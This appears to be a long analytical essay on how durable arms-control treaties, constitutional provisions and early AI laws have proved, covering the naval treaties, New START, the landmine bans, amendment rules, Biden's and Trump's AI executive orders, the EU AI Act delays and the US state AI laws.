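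A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller warships. It also postponed nearly all replacement of old battleships until the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Japan got equality in submarines and 70% of the American tonnage in destroyers, but only 60% in heavy cruisers. Many Japanese officers were furious. An ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had accepted the treaty, and Hamaguchi died the next year. Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, naval officers murdered another prime minister in 1932, and over the next two years the navy forced out senior officers who supported the treaties.

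Japan also looked stronger than it was. It had built nearly up to its limits, while Congress had refused to pay for all the ships the United States was allowed.

The treaty would expire at the end of 1936 only if a party gave two years' notice. Japan did so on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. In its note, which the U.S. Department of State later published, Japan said it wanted to end "the ratio system". It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly so that the break would look friendlier, but none agreed. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed regret on behalf of the United States but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

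Once the limits expired, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed. By late 1941 Japan's navy had reached about 70% of the American navy's tonnage. But the United States had started building on a scale Japan could not match, and Japanese planners went to war when they did partly because they expected that share to fall to about 30% by 1944.

Japan left a treaty that protected it from a naval race it was going to lose. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the end of the naval limits to political changes in Japan and Germany, and the Japanese evidence supports them. Japan's navy had grown relative to America's, but the country's capacity to win a race had grown much less. The larger changes were in who governed Japan and how much they resented a lower ratio.

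### The treaties between Washington and Moscow

Four treaties that limited American and Russian forces have ended this century.

| Treaty | Signed | What it limited | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) | 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | The United States left in June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) | 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States left in August 2019 |
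| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) | 1990 | Tanks, artillery, aircraft and other non-nuclear arms | Russia left in November 2023 |
| New START | 2010 | Long-range nuclear weapons | It expired in February 2026 |

The ABM Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences so that neither side could strike first and hope to block the retaliation. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments usually have several aims in signing an arms control treaty, and that President Richard Nixon sought disarmament, stability and military advantage from the ABM Treaty. By 2001 the United States saw less to gain from it. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal, saying the country needed defences against states such as North Korea and Iran.

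Russia objected but could do little, with an economy about 3% the size of America's at market exchange rates. Putin called the decision a mistake and said it did not threaten Russia. The day after the treaty ended, Russia abandoned START II, a nuclear agreement that had never come into force, and in 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal. The United States probably withdrew less because of technology than because it no longer feared Russia's response and Bush's party had wanted missile defences for years. American interceptors still had a patchy test record in 2002.

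The CFE Treaty is the clearest case of a shift in power between the parties. It gave NATO and its communist rival, the Warsaw Pact, equal ceilings, such as 20,000 tanks each. Within fourteen months of the signing, both the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, and by 2004 Moscow's last allies in the pact had all joined NATO. The parties agreed in 1999 to replace the two blocs' ceilings with national ones, but NATO members refused to ratify the change until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the treaty in 2007 and formally left in 2023. By then the treaty had achieved much of its purpose, since the parties had destroyed more than 50,000 tanks, guns and other weapons.

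Cheating played a larger part in the end of the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that could fly farther than the treaty allowed. Russia denied it, and in 2019 displayed the missile with a stated range of 480 km, just under the limit. NATO backed the American finding. But the United States stayed in the treaty for five years after making the accusation, so cheating alone doesn't explain the timing.

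China does more to explain the collapse of the INF Treaty. It had never joined, and had built a formidable force of missiles of the kind the treaty banned. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) says that the United States wanted fewer restraints in the Indo-Pacific. In April 2024, the United States sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, within reach of China's coast. Putin had complained as early as 2007 that the treaty bound only two countries while others armed themselves.

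### New START

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, so that neither could keep a large reserve ready for a sudden build-up. It was the first treaty to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile directly, and each country could inspect the other up to eighteen times a year. The negotiators even agreed that inspectors could bring two rolls of adhesive tape, according to *Nukes Without Limits*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

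The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19, and inspections never resumed. On 28 February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia gave notice that it was suspending inspections and exchanges of data. It said it would keep to the treaty's limits, and largely did. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball 2026) cites an American finding that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during 2024, but had undertaken no large-scale activity above the limits. The treaty therefore kept restraining Russia for a while after inspections stopped.

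New START could be extended only once, for five years, and the American and Russian presidents extended it in 2021, two days before it was due to expire. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The two governments made no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. As those six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had said it wanted a better agreement that included China, and cited a source who said there was no dialogue at all between the United States and Russia. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms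 Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), it also had no timetable, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply. But Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two countries must first make deep cuts to their arsenals.

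The United States has set aside $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes it had closed to meet the treaty's limits. CFR cites some estimates that it could deploy another 1,900 warheads within a decade, bringing its total to more than double the old limit. Russia has even more warheads in reserve. RAND doubts that this will lead to a Cold War-style race soon, since both sides are confident that they could retaliate after an attack.

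### A third power

China's arsenal has more than doubled in five years to about 600 warheads, according to RAND. It is still much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals, and Chinese officials say it would be unfair to ask China to stop expanding it. But the United States may have to deter both Russia and China, so a limit that makes its arsenal equal to Russia's no longer looks safe to it.

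Adding a third country to a two-country arms treaty is hard partly because the countries may want limits that are mathematically incompatible. Suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on having as many as the United States. If China has 600, the United States needs at least 600 more than Russia, so no numbers can satisfy both. The United States may settle for less than this.

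Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the world. If that was one of the main attractions of arms control, such treaties become less attractive to them when a rising third power ends that dominance.

Some American critics think arms control itself was unsound. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it, so the two sides cannot want the same limits. A National Institute for Public Policy paper (NIPP, 2026) adds that the United States tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty fits that claim, since the United States stayed in it for five years after accusing Russia of violating it. New START fits less well, since Russia mostly observed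 the limits even without inspections. The ABM Treaty does not fit at all, since the United States ended it to build missile defences.

Domestic politics makes old limits hard to replace. To win the Senate's consent to New START, President Barack Obama had to offer a plan to spend $85 billion on nuclear weapons facilities over ten years. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, only a few votes more than the required two-thirds, and has not approved another nuclear arms treaty since.

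### The landmine and cluster munition bans

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids all its members to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines, rather than setting a ratio between their arsenals. Five NATO members, all bordering Russia, have nevertheless left it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, and the mine-clearance charity MAG gave the dates as 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) confirms that all five have left.

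Five countries have left the Mine Ban Treaty, the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). All five governments gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Russia had never joined the treaty, so they could not invoke it to keep Russian mines away, and they had little reason to think their own restraint would influence Russia. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Finland intends to acquire a million, according to *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades* (Overton, 2026), published by a group that campaigns against such weapons.

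Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not permit suspension or let a state at war withdraw. The other members rejected the move, but they had no practical way to stop a country under invasion from laying mines.

Lithuania had already left the 2008 ban on cluster munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined it. Euronews' *Lithuania takes further step towards lifting nuclear weapons ban* (2026) reports that Lithuania is also moving to lift its constitutional ban on nuclear weapons on its territory.

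The military value of these exits is doubtful. An analysis on ReliefWeb, a humanitarian news service, argues that governments were mainly showing that they would do everything possible to defend themselves. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in both bans, so the greater threat made withdrawal more attractive but did not force it. Both bans have also kept most of their members. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts 124 countries in the cluster munitions convention, and the mine ban still has about 160.

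### Why there are so few limits to break

The treaties above are exceptions, because states usually arm without any agreed limits. Coe and Vaynman find this puzzling because an arms race costs both sides a great deal and often barely changes their relative strength, so both could save money by agreeing not to have one.

A state could remove its rivals' fear that it will cheat on an arms control treaty by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that it often won't, because inspectors who can confirm that a base has no forbidden weapons can also learn how to attack it. A workable treaty needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep to the treaty.

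A simplified version of their model, with illustrative numbers, shows how this can rule out a deal. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 a year and has a one-in-five chance of succeeding each year. Success would leave the cheat 30 better off than if the treaty had simply collapsed, so a year of cheating is worth 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5 on average. Losing the treaty's benefits would leave it 10 worse off. The other side always notices a finished weapon, and it spots an unfinished programme with probability *p*.

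- The chance of losing the treaty is 0.2 + 0.8*p*.
- Cheating stops being worthwhile when 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*p*) is at least 5, which means that *p* must be at least 0.375.
- If satellites and spies can achieve that on their own, the two sides can make a deal without inspections.
- If they can't, the country has to admit inspectors. But if any *p* above 0.3 would reveal so much that the inspecting side would prefer to attack, no level of access works and there is no deal.

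Coe and Vaynman show that without the second danger, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the country could accept closer inspection.

This explains what the great powers chose to limit between the world wars. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could easily see them, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on aircraft or armies would have required inspectors, because aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production and armies could call up reservists. Britain opposed inspections because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it did not want other countries to find out.

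But spies were less reliable than this implies. Several Japanese cruisers exceeded their 10,000-ton limit by about a tenth. Japan later built the *Yamato* behind screens, and foreign navies badly underestimated its size. The treaty had expired by then, but the episode suggests that a determined government could have hidden a large breach while the treaty was in force.

The INF negotiations are a better test because the trade-off changed during the talks. The Americans first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at only one missile factory on each side. A sensor there could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and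 incompetence.

Iraq before 2003 shows how badly the trade-off can go. Iraq had stopped its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them later. The office that hid those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents among earlier inspectors. Saddam blocked inspections of his palaces and security offices partly to avoid being overthrown, and the US government took this as evidence that he still had weapons.

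Coe and Vaynman chose three very different settings to see how widely their theory applies. The arms races in those settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but three settings can't show that the trade-off caused most of the failures elsewhere. The theory also explains more about why states sign treaties than why they leave them. Monitoring had not become harder when Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934 or when Bush did in 2001.

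### Four treaties that lasted

Other arms treaties have survived the collapse of the Soviet Union and the rise of China. The Antarctic Treaty, in force since 1961, bans military bases and weapons tests on the continent and sets aside the question of who owns it. Any of the main parties can inspect any station at any time. Argentina and Britain have overlapping claims in Antarctica and fought a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, yet both kept to the treaty. No member has left, and nobody has found a serious military breach, although some stations have satellite equipment that armed forces could also use.

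The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and as far as anyone knows, none has. But complying has required little, because the treaty allows nuclear missiles to pass through space and does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union tested a system that could send a warhead partway around the Earth, and avoided a clear breach by not completing an orbit. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that restated the ban.

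The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers and bars every other member from acquiring nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American protection also persuaded allies such as Japan and West Germany that they didn't need their own weapons. Three of the nine, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes while they were members. The five recognised powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but more than half a century later no treaty limits their arsenals.

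Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, have destroyed all the chemical weapons they declared, more than 70,000 tonnes, under inspection. Some kept undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American attack, and continued to gas its own people. Britain found Russia responsible for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Neither country left the convention, and after Syria's government fell in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors in.

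China belongs to all four treaties, so its rise did not leave the other members bound by limits it could ignore. Three of the four also apply the same ban to everyone. If a country's economy doubles, a ban on chemical weapons still binds it and its rivals equally, whereas a 5:5:3 ratio starts to look outdated. The NPT is unequal, but it gives countries without the bomb some assurance that their neighbours will not get one, and the nuclear powers have their own reasons to enforce it.

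Equal rules were not enough to keep every member in the mine ban, because the country that its neighbours feared most had not joined. Even when every great power joins a treaty, one can still break it. The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections, and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history while the convention remained in force.

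These treaties also mostly forbid things that powerful states could do without. Generals had found chemical weapons of limited use against troops with protective equipment. A nuclear weapon in orbit offered little advantage over a missile on the ground, and Antarctica was a poor place for a military base. Technology can change what states are willing to do without. A weapon that could disable hundreds of satellites at once would be worth far more to Russia now, when its opponents depend on them, than in 1967.

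## Can a commitment be written so that it lasts longer?

People who draft a constitution can choose how hard it will be to amend, and Elkins and colleagues found that this is one of the most important choices they make. A constitution that is one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of reaching age 50, while one that is one standard deviation harder to amend has a 13% chance. If the risk were the same every year, about 0.7% of the easier constitutions and about 4% of the harder ones would end each year.

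This fits the team's view that presidents who can amend a constitution have less reason to replace it.

### Measuring ease of amendment

It is hard to tell from a constitution's text alone how easy it is to amend. A two-thirds vote in one chamber could be easier or harder to win than a simple majority in two chambers followed by a referendum. Counting amendments doesn't solve the problem, because the crises that lead to amendments also lead countries to replace their constitutions.

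Elkins and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence. For each country and year, they recorded whether an amendment passed. They then estimated how the chance of an amendment depended on the procedure, including how many bodies had to agree and how large a majority the legislature needed, while controlling for coups, wealth, ethnic diversity and the other conditions in their main model. They used these estimates to calculate how often each procedure would produce amendments in an otherwise average country. Their survival curves compare two procedures, one with an 18% chance of an amendment each year and one with a 1% chance.

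The gap in survival may be smaller than it looks. The team used these estimated chances to predict survival without allowing for their uncertainty. Countries also choose their own procedures, and politicians who trust each other may be more willing to accept an easy one, so their constitution might have lasted anyway.

Researchers also disagree about which constitutions are hard to amend. Tsebelis, in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, notes that most published rankings correlate weakly with each other. His index has a correlation of 0.09 with Ginsburg and Melton's.

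### Rules or habits?

Ginsburg and Melton, two of the researchers behind the original finding, later questioned how much the amendment procedure matters. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they analysed 790 constitutions and found that the formal rules had no statistically significant effect on how often a constitution was amended. The best predictor was how often the country had amended its previous constitution. They attribute this to an "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable.

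But a new constitution often keeps the old amendment procedure, so a steady rate of amendment could reflect unchanged rules rather than an unchanged culture. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that, on this measure, American amendment culture is "fossilized", because nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation. Americans did try, but the Articles required every state to agree, and Rhode Island alone blocked a federal import duty in 1782.

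Tsebelis studied 103 democracies and used experts' ratings to separate important amendments from trivial ones. Countries with rigid amendment procedures rarely changed their constitutions, while those with easy procedures varied widely in how often they did, and some hardly ever did. His estimates imply that raising a country's rigidity from 0.5 to 1.5 on his index, which covers most of the range, reduces important amendments from about one every six years to one every forty. Drafters can therefore make amendments rare, but they can't ensure that a country will use an easy procedure when it needs to.

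### The document and the promise

An easy amendment procedure keeps a constitution in force by letting its content change, as Norway's did. But an amendment could remove a particular promise, just as replacing the whole constitution could.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. According to figures from the team's book cited by Versteeg and Zackin, in *American Constitutional Exceptionalism Revisited*, an amendment changes 3% of topics, against 19% for a replacement. Combining these figures with the yearly risks above gives:

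- **Easy to amend:** 0.7% × 19% + 18% × 3% = about 0.7% of topics changed a year.
- **Hard to amend:** 4% × 19% + 1% × 3% = about 0.8% of topics changed a year.

The easily amended document is more than five times as likely to reach age 50, but the typical topic in it is barely more likely to last. These figures are only a guide, because they count added topics as well as lost ones and leave out changes to the rules on a topic.

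A promise that restrains the powerful is also more likely to be targeted than a typical constitutional topic. A demanding amendment procedure protects it from rulers who follow the rules but lack the votes to change it. The procedure does little to stop rulers who are willing to replace the constitution, and it may lead them to discard the rest of the document too.

Some constitutions make only certain clauses especially hard to change. Myanmar's 2008 constitution requires more than 75% of the legislature to approve any amendment, and some amendments also need a referendum. The army, which wrote the constitution, appoints a quarter of the legislature and can therefore block any amendment. The elected government tried to reduce the army's role in 2020 and failed, but the army still seized power the following year.

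### Courts, referendums and length

Constitutions that let courts review laws are 43% less likely to end in any given year than those that don't, other things being equal. Elkins and colleagues think this is because judges can adapt an old text by reinterpreting it. Like easy amendment, though, reinterpretation can weaken a promise until it means very little. The model includes only whether the constitution provides for judicial review, not whether judges dare to use it.

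Constitutions approved by a referendum or an elected convention tend to last longer in democracies but not in autocracies, where a vote may reveal little about what people want. This difference is significant only at the 10% level, which is fairly weak evidence.

The team found that long constitutions tend to last longer than short ones. They had expected the opposite, because detailed commitments give rulers more to object to. Ginsburg and Melton have since suggested that people who can agree on details probably trust each other, that clear rules help in a crisis, and that specific benefits give powerful groups a reason to defend the document. These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the result was known.

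The United States Constitution has outlasted all the others, even though it is short, hard to amend and the work of a narrow group. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, don't recommend copying it. They compare it to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 despite smoking for most of her life.

### Clauses that forbid amendment

Some drafters have tried to rule out any change. In *Made to Be Broken*, an interview in The Sun, the constitutional scholar Richard Albert cites the Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, which John Locke wrote in 1669 to last for all time. The colony's owners issued a revised version the next year.

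A more common approach is to protect a few principles from amendment. Norway's constitution of 1814 forbade amendments that would alter its "spirit". Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The drafters had seen the Nazis use a two-thirds vote to dismantle the Weimar constitution, and wanted some principles that no majority could change.

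In Roznai's survey of more than 700 constitutions, 17% of those adopted between 1789 and 1944 had an unamendable clause, compared with 27% of those from 1945 to 1988 and 54% of those from 1989 to 2013.

Such a clause needs someone to enforce it. Germany's Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that violates Article 79(3), but it has never done so. In 1970 it voted five to three to uphold an amendment that let the government tap people's phones without telling them and kept courts from reviewing the taps. The clause may have discouraged politicians from proposing worse amendments, but nobody can measure how often.

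Turkey's court has been bolder. In 2008 parliament voted by 411 to 103 for amendments meant to let women wear headscarves at universities. The court annulled them because the constitution makes secularism unamendable. But from 2010 the authorities stopped enforcing the headscarf ban, even though the secularism clause had not changed.

Honduras's 1982 constitution barred presidents from seeking re-election and forbade anyone to amend that rule. In 2015 the Supreme Court declared the ban inapplicable, ruling that it violated other rights, such as freedom of expression. President Juan Orlando Hernández then ran again and took office for a second term.

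A ruler can also replace the whole constitution. Niger's 1999 constitution made its two-term limit unamendable. In 2009 President Mamadou Tandja, nearing the end of his second term, proposed a referendum on a new constitution. When the Constitutional Court objected, he dissolved it and held the referendum. Soldiers overthrew him six months later. Tunisia's 2014 constitution had several unamendable clauses, but President Kais Saied replaced it in 2022.

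Some bans on amendment have an end date. The United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. The bar held, and Congress outlawed the trade from the first day it could. In 1828 Bolivia forbade any amendment of its constitution for ten years, but by 1831 it had a new constitution.

### Detail and frequent revision

Many constitution writers don't try to make the text permanent. Versteeg and Zackin found that countries amended or replaced their constitutions in 21% of years on average, and American states in 35%. Longer constitutions tended to change more often, with a correlation of 0.51 between length and the rate of revision.

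Constitutional theorists usually say that the point of a constitution is to put broad principles beyond easy change. Versteeg and Zackin (2016), in *Constitutions Unentrenched*, reply that most democratic constitutions today are poorly suited to this. In their account, drafters distrust officials, including judges, and try to control them with very specific instructions, which drafters then have to keep updating as circumstances change. Drafters may also find it easier to agree on a detailed rule if they know they can revise it later.

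New York's protection of its forests shows how this can make a promise last. Since 1894 the state's constitution has required that its forest preserve stay "forever" wild. Voters have approved exceptions one at a time, and the text now specifies how many miles of ski trails the state may build on Whiteface Mountain and how wide they can be. The state kept the promise when it rewrote much of its constitution in 1938.

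This method protects only people who can win votes when the text comes up for revision, so it doesn't protect a minority that most voters dislike or anyone who can't vote. It also depends on elections that the government can lose, because a ruler who controls the legislature can use the same easy procedure to remove limits on their power.

Some constitutions require regular reconsideration. Papua New Guinea's constitution calls for a review every three years, and twelve American states must ask voters at intervals of seven to twenty years whether to hold a constitutional convention. New York's voters voted against a convention in 1997 and 2017.

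### When technology changes

Elkins and colleagues argue that how flexible a constitution should be depends partly on how fast its surroundings change. A rigid text that suits a country at first may keep working if technology changes slowly, but may fail if technology changes fast. Their example of an outdated text is Germany's constitution of 1871, which had articles on railways and telegraphs. The example shows that detailed provisions can become outdated, but not that this brings a constitution to an end, because the 1871 constitution ended when Germany lost a war and had a revolution.

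Broad wording lasts longer, but someone has to decide how it applies to each new invention. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment (1791) protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that this did not cover wiretapping, because the police had not entered anyone's house. The Court reversed itself in 1967, after telephone users had gone without the amendment's protection for 39 years, although it was in force throughout.

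Treaty drafters face the same choice. In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". They limited the ban to five years, partly because an American delegate argued that aircraft might become accurate enough to make war more humane. A second conference, in 1907, renewed the ban until the end of a third conference, which never met, so it has never formally expired. But France and Germany, among others, did not join the renewal, and the ban had no influence on the bombing campaigns of either world war.

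The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with new inventions better because it defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical, including one invented after the treaty was written, counts if someone intends to use it for a forbidden purpose. The convention also lists chemicals that need closer inspection, and its members can update these lists without negotiating a new treaty. In 2019, after the attack in Salisbury, they added the family of nerve agents used there.

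### Terms, reviews and exits in treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, gives its members more power to adapt it. A two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already covered, and the decision binds every member without further ratification. Members have tightened the limits this way several times. Covering a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A government therefore knows before it joins which subjects it can be outvoted on.

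A fixed term forces members to decide whether they still want a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years because several countries without nuclear weapons did not want to promise never to acquire them. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The extension removed the danger that the treaty would lapse, but countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it expire if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. Members still review the treaty about every five years, but the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed statement.

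Notice periods can keep a state in a treaty until its government changes. Under the Paris Agreement, no state could give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and withdrawal took another year. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. The United States soon rejoined under his successor. The three-year wait had passed by the time Trump returned to office, so the second withdrawal took only a year.

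Drafters can also persuade states to accept rules that are hard to change by giving them a way to leave. In 1991 the Antarctic Treaty's members agreed to ban mining on the continent. Until 2048, lifting the ban requires the consent of every voting member. The United States would not sign until the others added an exit clause. Under that clause, if an amendment adopted after 2048 has not taken effect within three years, any member can give notice and leave the agreement two years later.

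## How have the first legal commitments about AI held up?

Governments and companies began making formal commitments about advanced AI only a few years ago and have already revoked, postponed or rewritten several of them. These commitments have faced elections, lobbying and competition but no coup, war or collapse, so they are a mild test of how well such promises last. They range from presidential orders to company policies, and some kinds have been much easier to undo than others.

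### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an instruction to federal agencies, on 30 October 2023. It required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report their plans for training powerful models, their measures to protect those models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Commerce Department chose another threshold, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it.

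Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as one of 78 items. The opening section criticises policies on diversity, immigration and climate, and does not mention AI. The revocation is good evidence that a new president can easily cancel a predecessor's orders, but weak evidence of what happens to AI rules in particular as AI becomes more consequential.

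The government's AI Safety Institute, which had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their new models, survived under a new name. By 2026 Trump's administration also wanted to examine powerful models before release. His order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access. Nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. Defense One (2026) reports that an earlier outline had asked for 90 days, and that the White House dropped a stronger version after companies complained of overregulation.

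The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but the emphasis has moved from safety towards security against attacks. It warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join. Outsiders can't easily judge the terms, because the White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*. The government became interested in testing again within eighteen months, without restoring the companies' legal duty to report.

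Besides relying on companies to volunteer, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. A government can give up a general rule and still force a company to act when officials are worried about a particular model.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a statute that applies directly in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Bans on a few practices began in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began that August. The largest group of duties, which covers "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, was due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices.

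The EU was not ready because the bodies writing the technical standards were late, and so were many of the governments that had to set up supervisors. European leaders had also been calling since 2024 for less regulation of business. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission wanted the start date to depend partly on when the standards were ready, but the Parliament and member states settled on fixed dates. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, delays of sixteen and twelve months.

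The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main deadline it postponed.

Part of the delay's effect may be permanent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. Companies now have at least another year to bring systems to market under this exemption. It will probably matter more for machines that stay the same for years than for software that changes every few months.

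Other changes loosened some rules and tightened others. The original Act made companies ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Companies now have to support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Lawmakers also largely moved machinery out of the Act and into separate safety rules. But they banned, starting in December 2026, AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or sexual images of children. They also gave the EU's AI Office more power over systems built on general-purpose models.

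Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much, and is objecting that lawmakers kept most of it. They did keep the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for the companies building the most capable AI. But the duties on high-risk systems became law more than two years ago and do not yet bind anyone.

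### State laws and federal override

California and New York passed the first American laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, then signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents (normally within 15 days), and protect whistleblowers.

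New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed that ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

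A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which American lawyers call preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating similar language that November. They could not get it into the annual defence bill.

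Trump then tried an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he objected that a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. A president can't repeal a state law, so he told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. He also directed the head of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025).

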